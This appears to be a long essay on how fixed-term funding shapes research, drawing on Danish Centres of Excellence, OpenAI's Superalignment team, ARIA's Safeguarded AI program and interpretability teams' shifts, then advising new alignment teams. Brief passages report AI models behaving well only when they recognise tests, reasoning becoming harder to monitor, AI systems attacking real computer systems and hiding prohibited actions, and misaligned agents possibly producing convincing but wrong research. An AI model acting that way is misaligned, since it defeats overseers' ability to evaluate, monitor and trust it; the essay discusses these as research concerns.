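The Danish parliament set up the Danish National Research Foundation in 1991 with 2 billion kroner of its own, so its grants don't depend on each year's government budget. The foundation has since funded 131 Centres of Excellence. A centre gets six years of funding and can win four more, but none can be extended after that, however successful it has been.

Each centre has the equivalent of about 31 full-time staff on average, of whom about 19 are doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or assistant professors. Centres in recent rounds received an average of 57 to 66 million kroner for the first six years, or roughly €8 million to €9 million. According to the Danish National Research Foundation's *DNRF Self-assessment* (2025), the host institution normally pays the tenured staff, and the foundation's grant rarely pays for permanent posts. When a centre closes,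 its tenured professors therefore keep their jobs, while most of the younger researchers have to find new ones.

#### Why do so few centres close early?

The foundation evaluates a centre's results after four to five years. Three international experts review the centre, and the board interviews its leader before deciding whether to fund the last four years. Foundation staff and board members also visit every year, but they don't use what they discuss on these visits in funding decisions. A centre that fails the review still has a year or more left on its first grant, which serves as phase-down funding.

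Very few centres fail. Of 50 that started between 2006 and 2018, four ended during the first term and two after the review. The board renewed 44 of the 46 it reviewed, or 96%, compared with about 85% at HHMI's first review. One of the two centres it refused, which studied vitamins and vaccines, received a letter from the foundation in December 2016 (Danish National Research Foundation, 2016).

An international panel that evaluated the foundation in 2013 saw the small number of closures as a worrying sign that the board was unwilling to take risks. The board replies that centres whose plans fail are very good at finding new plans, and that a tougher review might discourage them from taking risks. The board had already lengthened the first term from five years to six for that reason, a change the panel endorsed.

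Both explanations fit the low closure rate, so it helps to know how risky the research was. *Centers of Excellence from the Danish National Research Foundation 1993-2005* (Alnor, Schneider and Degn, 2023) surveyed the managers of early centres. About 77% agreed that the grant had let them tolerate much more risk than other funding would have. But more of them disagreed than agreed that their research had been unusually uncertain, either in whether a method could be made to work or in whether there was anything to find.

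The centres seem to have had more freedom to take risks than they used. One person interviewed for the study suggested this was because the grants usually go to established researchers. Reviewers may also favour plans that look likely to work, since only 7% to 8% of applicants succeeded in the past decade. However, a project that succeeded 20 years ago can seem less uncertain in hindsight than it did at the time. Only 32 of 60 managers replied, and they described older centres than the 50 in the closure figures.

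#### What the centres produced

Alnor and colleagues examined the citations of 57 centres. At 11 centres, at least 30% of papers were among the most-cited 10% in the database, a share comparable to that of leading groups at American universities. At nine centres, the share was below the database average of 10%.

One of those nine, a centre for combinatorial chemistry at the Carlsberg Research Laboratory, did research that led to a Nobel Prize. Only about 8 of its 99 papers were in the top tenth by citations, so a reviewer who counted highly cited papers would have ranked it near the bottom. But one of its papers became a founding paper of "click chemistry", a way of joining molecules quickly and reliably, for which the centre's leader, Morten Meldal, shared the 2022 chemistry prize. The Danish National Research Foundation (2023) accepts that even ten years is often too short to judge what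 basic research contributes.

It's hard to say how much the terms of their funding contributed to the centres' success. From 2005 to 2010, the foundation's papers made up 8.1% of Danish publications and 11.3% of highly cited ones. The Danish research council, which used a mixture of grants, had 7.8% and 9.7%. Alnor and colleagues call the difference small, and would expect any funder that gave larger and longer grants to have a slight advantage. They didn't compare the centres with similar ones that had no end date, so we can't tell whether the ten-year limit helped or hurt.

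#### After the money stopped

Two-thirds of the managers said they had little or no difficulty finding outside money to continue the research, while a quarter said it was difficult. But most of the people interviewed at nine centres described the transition as hard. Some centres closed almost at once and their staff scattered, while others survived in a new form. A centre for biological sequence analysis helped lead to a university department, and the Søren Kierkegaard Research Center, which published 28 volumes of the philosopher's writings, secured state funding and was still active in 2023.

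Centres that had kept applying for other grants found it easier when the foundation's grant ended. Over their lifetimes, centres raise about one and a half times as much from other funders as they get from the foundation, and their hosts add about half as much as the foundation does. The foundation therefore provides only about a third of the total, so research can continue after its grant ends. A small alignment nonprofit with one funder would have much less to fall back on.

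Early closure didn't always end a line of work either. The foundation refused a second term to a centre for demographic research, but the centre's members described it as the start of several later grants and centres. Decades later, researchers still used the large datasets it had collected.

The Danish National Research Foundation (2025) reported that a new evaluation for the Danish ministry recommended keeping the foundation's activities at least at their current level. In its priorities for 2026 to 2030, the foundation keeps the centres as its main program. It says many early-career researchers lack mentoring and career guidance, and it plans to work with its centres on better career support.

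### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who already ran OpenAI's alignment research. They aimed to take no more than four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

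The team's most influential publication was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the researchers imitated this by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. They trained GPT-4 on the often mistaken answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2. When they added a method that reinforced GPT-4's confidence in its own answers, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked less well for training a model to predict which answers people would prefer. OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers.

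Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months into its planned four years. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He thought OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety. Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20% and had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power.

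OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into the rest of its research. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment but moved to Anthropic in August, as Leike had done in May. Also in August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the company.

Altman's statement doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its original promise, because safety work across a company can include testing products before release, which is different from long-term research on more capable systems. The original promise was also ambiguous. If it meant a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, the amount was fixed, and it would be only 2.5% of the company's total after three years if that total doubled every year. OpenAI hasn't published figures showing how much the team received,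 so the claim that OpenAI denied the team computing power rests on accounts from Leike and Fortune's unnamed sources.

Other former employees may have had more to say. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported on them in May 2024, and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

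The team also lost influence after November 2023, when Sutskever joined a board vote to dismiss Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever then left the board. It is unclear how much this affected the team's access to computing, but a research team inside a company usually needs an executive who will argue for its budget.

OpenAI published some of the team's research after closing the team, including a June 2024 paper on a method for finding interpretable patterns inside GPT-4, which Sutskever and Leike co-authored. The four-year deadline itself explains little of what happened, good or bad, because OpenAI closed the team long before the deadline could have had much effect.

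### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also gives its program directors a lot of discretion and limited time. Its main AI safety program has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The program started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as electricity grids with mathematical guarantees of safety. One group of researchers would develop the mathematical tools, another would train AI to use them, and a third would try them on real problems. ARIA hoped the results would help persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its actions against a formal specification.

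#### Cancelling the machine-learning work

ARIA set aside £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for one nonprofit to do the machine-learning work. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, then cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the program's first director, explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought companies would soon develop many of the same abilities anyway. He had come to believe that ARIA would probably select none of the applicants.

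Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that he could stop until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it. The chief executive agreed soon afterwards. Directors with the authority to end a project may therefore still need a colleague to remind them to use it.

The decision was hard on the teams that had prepared proposals, but if ARIA had already signed a contract for the full £18 million, it might have spent the money on work its own director no longer thought useful. Instead, the agency moved the money into the mathematical tools and did not change its contracts with the researchers already building them.

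#### From AI safety to cybersecurity

ARIA then made a larger change, dropping the second round of funding for applications such as electricity grids and moving its focus to cybersecurity. It let the existing projects run to their scheduled end and considered extensions for a few of the best. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program since before it began, replaced him as director. Fisher, who had started HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive.

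In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann acknowledges that international agreement on the gatekeeper idea has become less likely. The program now aims to have large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct, beginning with systems that need strong protection from hackers. This goal seems more achievable by 2027 than the old one, and secure software would be useful if AI made cyberattacks easier. But the new goal does less to solve the original problem of keeping control of very powerful AI.

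By May 2026 ARIA had allocated all the money for tools but still had some for applications. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA now accepts proposals at any time, reviews them every quarter and expects to fund only a small number. Successful teams will work in eight-week cycles, and specialists will attack each system the teams build. If the program ends on schedule, a team that starts in April 2027 will have nine months, enough for four complete cycles.

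It is too early to say what the program has achieved. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after it has ended. She says it is still unsettled who will maintain its open-source tools, write the documentation and set standards.

### What does a deadline do to a team?

Convergent's founders believe a fixed end date helps their teams concentrate. This is plausible, since a deadline gives people a reason to choose what to work on, but none of these programs had a comparison group that did the same work without one. The evidence that deadlines make researchers more focused is therefore mostly the opinion of people who chose to use them.

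A deadline discourages exploration once too little time is left to benefit from a new idea. The team in the earlier worked example needed 2.33 years to try a new idea and make up for what it lost by trying it, so it should not start a trial with less time than that left. This leaves more than seven and a half years for starting trials in a ten-year Danish centre, 20 months in a four-year program, and only 14 months in Safeguarded AI's three and a half years.

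If the team could learn the same amount from a three-month trial, it would need only seven months in total to come out ahead. A short program can therefore spend most of its time exploring if it chooses questions it can answer quickly, though this would steer it away from ideas that take a long time to test.

#### Freedom from renewal

The Danish centres provide the best evidence that a long fixed term can free people from worrying about the next grant, although this evidence is still testimony. When Alnor and colleagues asked which features of the grant had mattered most, 23 of the 25 managers who answered mentioned its length. One valued being able to work with skilled colleagues "without worrying too much about next employment". Former junior researchers described a collective spirit that made them more willing to try risky ideas, and contrasted it with the intense competition they faced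 later.

Centres that never looked for other money had a harder time when their funding ended. A fixed term doesn't entirely free a director from fundraising, unless everyone is content to leave when it finishes. But the director knows the end date years ahead and can plan for it, which FTX's grantees could not do in 2022.

#### Leaving before the end

Staff have a reason to leave early, since anyone who stays until the last day may then have no job. Suppose a team of 20 loses 5% of its remaining members each month during the final year and replaces nobody, because few people would accept such a short job. About 11 would remain at the end. If the people with the most job offers leave first, the team may lose its most experienced engineers when it needs them to finish the work.

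It is unclear how often people leave before a program ends. Alnor and colleagues didn't measure when people left the Danish centres, and doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers would have moved on after a few years anyway. The study of late NIH renewals found that even short gaps in funding drove junior staff out, but those people didn't know when the money would arrive. A known end date might cause less panic but still lead people to look for new jobs earlier. DARPA's performers have less reason to leave, because their employers can move them to other work.

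#### Who looks after the results?

Software and data need more maintenance than a published paper. Former members of a Danish labour-market research centre said its data were expensive to maintain, which made upkeep difficult when the grant ran out. People from the Kierkegaard centre similarly thought its reputation would fade unless somebody kept renewing the work.

Alignment teams could easily leave similar problems behind. A test for deception may stop working when companies change how they train their models, and a tool for examining one model may need a lot of adjustment for the next. If the team that built the test or tool has closed, other researchers may keep using an outdated version without knowing it has become unreliable.

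## Does slow exploratory work pay if powerful AI may arrive soon?

Alignment researchers, unlike the staff of a time-limited program, don't know how long they have. Some forecasters think that within a year or two AI could become so powerful that unfinished alignment research would come too late. If they are right, even a good idea that takes four years to test may be worth very little. Two leading teams in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, have already moved away from their slowest work.

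### Two interpretability teams change direction

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks, and was disappointed by how little progress it and others had made. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finds a similar task on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first.

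The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are separate models that break a network's internal activity into parts people can understand. It judged progress largely by how accurately these parts reproduced the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how high they had to be for the method to be useful. The team learned more by testing autoencoders on specific tasks. For example, it had expected detectors based on them to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but the team decided they weren't useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

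Nanda opened a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. By comparing just two prompts, Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to noticing a test. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers understood only a small part of what the model was doing.

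Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants its research to be useful within about ten years. It particularly values results within two to five years, because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, might arrive by then. But the team would favour quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it doubts that long projects without clear milestones make much progress.

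Anthropic's interpretability team had also been trying to understand neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide prohibited actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did this, and interpretability may let them find out.

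Both teams still explore, and exploration doesn't have to be slow. Google DeepMind's researchers follow their curiosity, but they aim to stop after two weeks and look for a task that would test what they think they have found. Lindsey's team continues some basic research on how models think. Both teams also changed their research without closing, but their employers need help with current models, so they may have found the new priorities easier to support than the old ones.

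### How soon might it be too late?

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI would probably replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The group counts AI as replacing these researchers once a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best researchers working without AI. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

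Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had given only a 50% chance of reaching the first of these points before 2029. The main new evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but would not have been surprised by an overall speed anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They thought the subject was urgent, so they published before settling why their previous model was wrong.

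On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change would limit how quickly AI transforms society. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked results, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

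These views conflict less than they seem to, because AI could transform research inside a few companies long before it transforms most other workplaces. An alignment project's deadline therefore depends on who will use the result. A method for keeping automated AI researchers honest has to be ready before a company relies on them, which could be in 2027. A method for checking AI agents in hospitals could be finished many years later and might still be useful, if hospitals adopt the agents slowly.

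### The case for slow work

Slow research is most likely to be useful if powerful AI arrives later than Lifland and colleagues expect. If AGI is 15 years away and alignment researchers spend all that time on problems with whatever models are current, the tools they build might be obsolete by the time it arrives.

Near-term methods may also fail on stronger systems. Monitoring a model's written reasoning takes little effort and is useful today, but Lindsey's examples suggest it is already becoming less reliable. Google DeepMind's post gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model openly decides to lie. Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team's remedy is to keep checking whether its test tasks still resemble the real problem, but researchers can't fully check this for models that don't exist yet.

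Fundamental research can also turn out to be useful in ways nobody foresaw, as the work on Yellowstone's bacteria did. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical forum post, raises a related concern about benchmarks. Interpretability takes extra work, yet researchers judge it against simpler methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. The research that survives may be work that improved benchmark scores rather than anyone's understanding. Google DeepMind's approach is less strict than this suggests, because it also counts a correct prediction about a model's behaviour as progress. Still, a two-week limit would make it hard to pursue a theory that takes three years to produce its first prediction.

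Full understanding may be more achievable than it looked in 2025. Early researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model. They concluded that neural networks pack unrelated ideas together, which led them to tools such as sparse autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, instead blames the difficulty on ordinary flaws in the model's design and weak tools for studying it. With later improvements to the design, he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer, and he thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, researchers would need to know much more than what each neuron responds to before they could predict what a whole model will do.

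#### Will AI finish what people start?

AI agents may be able to finish slow agendas that people begin. Resolution argued at its launch that the time to automate alignment research had come, because the most advanced AI systems could now make real progress on theory. It also thinks theorists have more ways to check whether they are right than researchers trying to raise benchmark scores. Resolution thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years, so its case for theory depends on AI speeding up the research enough, not on long timelines.

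Resolution and Google DeepMind both value quick feedback, but they look for it in different places. Theorists can check a proof, perhaps with a computer, but even a correct proof can be of little use for understanding real AI systems if its assumptions don't fit them. Google DeepMind's doubts about long projects that aren't tested against reality would apply to such theory, though its post predates Resolution. Resolution tries to address this problem partly by having theorists work alongside people who run experiments.

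The result reported by Kapoor and colleagues is also a problem for Resolution's plan, though they were not writing about Resolution. AI that can prove a precisely stated theorem may still be bad at choosing theorems that would help with alignment. People might have to make that choice for some time, so AI might shorten only part of the agenda. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve, and the new results could soon make this objection out of date.

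Researchers would also need to trust the AI agents that finish their work. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their best researchers. A subtly misaligned agent might produce alignment research that looks convincing but is wrong. Leaving a slow agenda for AI to complete is therefore safer if quicker research has already produced good ways to check the agents' work.

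### What lateness costs

A simple calculation shows how much better a slow agenda has to be. Suppose there is a 25% chance each year that AI advances so far that any later result is useless. A four-year agenda that produces nothing until it is finished will be in time with a probability of

0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32

HHMI investigators took four or five years to pull ahead of comparable scientists, so a funder hoping for similar gains would face odds like these. The team could instead do four one-year projects, each worth one unit if it is in time. Their expected yield is

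0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ ≈ 2.05

To match that, the agenda has to be worth about 6.5 of the short projects, compared with four if there were no risk of being late.

| Yearly chance that later results are useless | Chance the agenda is in time | Expected yield of four short projects | Value the agenda needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4.00 | 4 |
| 10% | 66% | 3.10 | 4.7 |
| 25% | 32% | 2.05 | 6.5 |
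| 50% | 6% | 0.94 | 15 |

Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast, and thinks research will be useless once AI can replace the best researchers, should use a figure of at least 50%. A four-year agenda would then have to be extraordinarily promising to be worth pursuing.

If AI tools let the team finish the agenda in two years, it would have a 0.56 probability of being done in time. Two one-year projects over the same period would yield an expected 1.31 projects finished in time, so the agenda would need to be worth only about 2.3 short projects to match them. But AI would probably speed up the short projects too. If the team could complete all four in those two years, the agenda would have to be worth about five. AI tools therefore strengthen the case for slow work mainly where they speed it up more than they speed up the alternatives.

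#### What the calculation leaves out

These values are averages over success and failure, so an agenda that is unlikely to succeed must be worth much more if it does. If each short project succeeds half the time and the agenda succeeds one time in ten, a successful agenda has to be worth about 32 successful short projects. Some fundamental ideas might be worth that much, but nobody can estimate this reliably.

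The calculation also assumes that an unfinished agenda is worth nothing. If the team could deliver half of the agenda's value after two years, the whole agenda would need to be worth only about 4.7 short projects, rather than 6.5 if all the value came at the end. If AI agents could take over an agenda that ran out of time and preserve 29% of its value, the requirement would fall to four short projects, the same as with no risk of finishing late.

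Short projects may all fail for the same reason. This doesn't change their average yield, but it raises the chance that none of them works. Suppose four monitoring projects each have a 50% chance of working. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all four fail is about 6%. If they all depend on models continuing to write down their reasoning, and would all work or all fail with that assumption, the chance is 50%. A slow agenda based on a different assumption would then be valuable because it could still succeed if the short projects failed.

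Finally, the 25% yearly risk is uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to be 45% or 5%, which still averages 25% in the first year. The agenda then needs to be worth only about 5.1 short projects. If powerful AI hasn't arrived after two or three years, the yearly risk is more likely to be 5% than 45%, and the agenda has a better chance of finishing than the original calculation implied.

### Hedging across timelines

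A funder can support both quick and slow work, so that some of its grants are useful whenever powerful AI arrives. Suppose it can pay for four one-year projects, a four-year agenda as valuable as six of those projects, or half of each, and the two risks are equally likely. To fund half of each, it splits its money between two sets of teams, without slowing either down.

| Expected yield | AI probably soon (45% a year) | AI probably later (5% a year) | Average |
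|---|---|---|---|
| Short projects | 1.11 | 3.52 | 2.32 |
| Four-year agenda | 0.55 | 4.89 | 2.72 |
| Half of each | 0.83 | 4.21 | 2.52 |

The agenda has the highest average payoff, so hedging means accepting a lower average. Hedging still makes sense if the first few teams on a problem contribute more than later ones. The tenth team building monitors for the same models, for example, will probably add less than the first. A funder may also want to avoid having almost no useful results if powerful AI arrives soon, because alignment failures might be especially dangerous then.

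Coefficient Giving hedges between short and long AI timelines partly through how it organises its staff. In 2025 Claire Zabel launched a team there to work out what the funder should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject and spread their grants across different possible timelines. One group can therefore plan for short timelines without every grantmaker having to assume them. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking, whose own timelines have shortened, still thinks most of its work would be worthwhile if transformative AI took much longer to arrive, so the funder may not have to give up much to hedge.

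A funder's hedge protects slow research only if the funder keeps paying for it when forecasts change. The AI Futures Project's forecast moved substantially in less than three months. If a funder shifted its money that quickly, a team with a four-year agenda couldn't count on four years of funding, even if the funder had plenty of money. The team would have reason to switch to shorter projects before anyone told it to.

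A single team can't hedge as easily as a funder can. Suppose six researchers spend half their time on a four-year agenda, so that it takes them eight years. If powerful AI has a 25% chance of arriving each year, their chance of finishing in time falls from 32% to 10%. A small team that wants to hedge would usually do better to look for a slow agenda with parts that are useful early. For example, an interpretability team trying to understand how models represent lies could build a rough lie detector along the way. Some theoretical work has no useful intermediate result, so the researchers doing it depend on a funder that can hedge for them.

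## How should a new alignment team be set up?

A new team can decide how to pay its staff, how long to test an idea, and what happens to people when an idea fails, even though it can't control when powerful AI arrives or whether its funder stays rich. Nobody has compared alignment teams set up in different ways, so the recommendations below are inferences. Some are based on fairly good evidence from other fields, and others on arithmetic and the habits of a few working teams.

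Suppose a new team has ten people and spends $4 million a year, $3 million of it on salaries. It has $8 million in hand, and its funder will decide in month 18 whether to renew.

### Secure pay and a reserve

The team should keep salaries separate from project money, promise that a failed project won't cost anyone their job, and hold back enough cash to keep that promise. If it reserves six months' salaries, or $1.5 million, the other $6.5 million pays for 19.5 months of full operation. The funder's decision, due in month 18, could then come six weeks late without the team touching the reserve. If the funder refuses in month 18, the team will still have $2 million, enough to pay everyone for another eight months if it stops all other spending at once.

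A team that kept to its planned budget would have that $2 million anyway. The reserve guards against the temptation to hire more people after a good start. If the team added five people in month 6 at the same average cost, its money would run out in month 18, just as the funder was deciding. Apart Research got into similar trouble when it planned its size on the assumption that its funding would keep growing.

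The evidence for secure pay is better than for most of the other choices here, but it is indirect. When professors were asked about hypothetical grants, longer grants made only those with tenure more willing to take risks. Another study found that late NIH renewals drove junior staff out of laboratories that had no second grant, but it did not measure risk-taking.

Job security could also let people slack off, which is why dismissing them more readily is sometimes optimal in Manso's model. In a team of ten, the director can usually see who is working, so the promise of security should protect people whose ideas fail but not those who don't work.

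The reserve also serves as phase-down funding if the funder refuses to renew. HHMI gave its investigators two years of phase-down funding, but no study has separated the effect of that funding from the rest of HHMI's terms. In the lemonade-stand experiment, a payment to people whose game ended early restored only about a third of the lost exploration, so phase-down funding alone probably can't make a team bold. Six months is a compromise, since it is about twice the median length of the NIH funding gaps that lasted more than a month, and a longer reserve would take more money from research.

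### How long can a trial last?

In the earlier worked example, a team trying a new idea lost 0.16 successes a year during the trial and gained an expected 0.12 a year afterwards. If the trial lasts t years and the team can count on T years of funding, exploring pays when

0.12 × (T − t) > 0.16 × t

or when T is more than about 2.3 times t.

| Funding the team can count on | Longest trial that breaks even |
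|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.6 months |
| 12 months | 5.1 months |
| 19.5 months | 8.4 months |
| 36 months | 15.4 months |

The ten-person team can therefore run trials of up to about eight months. Without the reserve that gives staff security, it could count on 24 months of full operation, and the limit would be just over ten months. The limit also shrinks as the money runs down, so the team should start its longest trials first. By month 12 it has only 7.5 months of full operation left and shouldn't start a trial longer than about three months unless it is confident of renewal.

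An eight-month trial is barely worth running, though, because over the 19.5 months it would give the team only about 1% more successes than the known method.

Shorter trials do much better because each failure takes two months instead of eight. In the same eight months, the team could try up to four ideas, stopping as soon as it found a good one. If each idea has an independent 30% chance of being good, the team has a 76% chance of finding at least one and can expect about 40% more successes than with the known method.

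This assumes that two months is long enough to get a clear answer. If the short trials overlooked half of the good ideas, the expected improvement would fall from 40% to about 19%, which is still far better than one long trial. But some questions can't be answered in two months, and a team that ran only short trials would end up choosing ideas because they were quick to test.

The figure of 2.3 also depends on the made-up probabilities in the example. An idea with a larger potential payoff would justify a longer trial, and one less likely to succeed would need a faster test or a larger payoff. The rule is most useful for checking a plan. If a proposed trial would take more than half of the time the team can count on, someone should explain why the idea is unusually valuable.

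### What AI agents shorten

AI agents can make some trials much cheaper. In September 2026 Resolution used them to formalise a major theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, which meant writing out the proof in a language that a computer can check. Hironaka showed that certain geometric shapes with sharp points or crossings can be replaced by closely related smooth ones. Singular learning theory, which several of Resolution's researchers work on, relies on this result.

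*Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) reports that a researcher and some agents first wrote a short plan that people could follow and a 112-page plan that broke the proof into small steps. A coordinating agent then assigned the steps to other agents, which worked out the mathematics, wrote the code and checked that the project was on track. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in model use and produced about 600,000 lines of code. The example team spends that amount of money every 12 days.

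Before such agents existed, formalising a big result took years. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Prove2Me* that the Liquid Tensor Experiment took a community of volunteers and specialists about 18 months, and that a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem has five years of funding. These theorems differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that work that would once have used up a whole grant can now fit inside a short trial.

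The week doesn't cover all of the work. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026), a researcher stepped in at about 30 points, a final audit followed, and the code then needed substantial refactoring. Resolution reported no test showing that the work had made a model safer. It regards the formalisation as groundwork, and Clark reports that Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of the theory.

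Mathematicians had also known for decades that the theorem was true, so the agents' task, though hard and expensive, was closer to exploitation than to exploration. A team trying to find out whether singular learning theory can make models safer doesn't know the answer in advance, and a faster proof removes only part of that uncertainty.

#### Agents that search for alignment methods

Agents can also look for new methods when there is a good way to score the methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave groups of five agents at most two days to reduce one kind of bad behaviour, such as deception or flattery, in a small model. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and tried again. For all ten kinds of behaviour, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never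 seen.

The researchers estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of training the models. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had also proposed methods, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human proposal. The comparison favored the agents because the human researchers couldn't test and refine their ideas.

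For a new team, this makes the first test of many ideas almost free if someone has already built a trustworthy measure of success. The study used problems chosen because they had one. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Building these measures may therefore become a larger part of a human researcher's job.

Agents shorten only some parts of a trial. Suppose a six-month trial consists of one month choosing the question, three months coding and running experiments, and two months working out what the results mean. If agents do the middle part six times faster, it takes two weeks, but the whole trial still takes three and a half months. That is still a big improvement, because the team would need about 8 months of funding to justify the trial instead of 14.

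Resolution's founders make a similar point about their own plans. They think AI systems aren't yet as good as the best human researchers at judging which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Agents also don't shorten the time it takes to recruit a colleague or persuade a company to adopt a method, or the wait for a model that shows the behaviour in question.

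Agents don't always make research cheap, either. Mirendil, a startup that works on automating AI research, had one researcher build a coding model in three and a half months, with agents writing more than 99% of the code. Clark thinks that a year earlier this would have taken a team of ten or more. But the computing cost was reported only as less than $10 million, so it could have exceeded the example team's entire budget. A team that relies on agents may need to move money from salaries to computing, which makes it harder to keep a reserve for staff.

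### Writing a stop rule

The team should write a stop rule for each trial before anyone has results to defend. The theoretical case is strong, because a funder or director who can stop a project early can risk starting more uncertain ones. Evidence on how to do this in alignment comes mostly from what a few teams say has worked for them.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team backs up its two-week limit on exploration with regular checks. Every few days, researchers ask what the main idea is and whether they have been sidetracked. When the time is up, they ideally talk to someone outside the project. If they haven't found a task to test their insight but want to continue, they should set a new time limit and not extend that one.

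Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic has had success with looser limits. In one project, researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal, investigating what a model's "assistant" character consists of. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to that character, and could then ask whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind's researchers think the project might have made no progress if it had started with a fixed task. They attribute the team's success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover. Most new teams outside AI companies won't have that access, so they have more reason to set short time limits.

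Without a good test, a team can work for a long time without learning whether to stop, as Google DeepMind's team did in its first six months on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues later helped settle the question by comparing autoencoders with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity as input and need little compute. The autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

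A stop rule should name the simple method that the new one has to beat. The example team might plan for three people to spend ten weeks on a new way to detect hidden goals in a model, at a cost of about $230,000. They would stop if the new method found no more of the goals that colleagues had planted than careful questioning did. The colleagues should keep some test models back until the end, so that nobody can tune the method to them.

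The rule should also specify who decides and what the three people will do next if they stop. A colleague from outside the project should take part in the decision, because even the director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI program didn't think of cancelling its machine-learning competition until someone else suggested it.

Another practice from the automated researchers is worth copying. Chen and colleagues made each agent write a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it before training began, then froze the text so that the agent couldn't revise its reasoning to fit the result. People are at least as tempted to revise theirs. A page written in advance would also give a team a record of its failures with almost no extra work.

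A stop rule will sometimes end a good project that is slow to show results. The team could allow one slower project and judge it on an intermediate question, such as whether a proof works in a simplified case. It should fix the number of these exceptions in advance, because the rule has no effect if the director exempts everyone.

### Safe work alongside exploration

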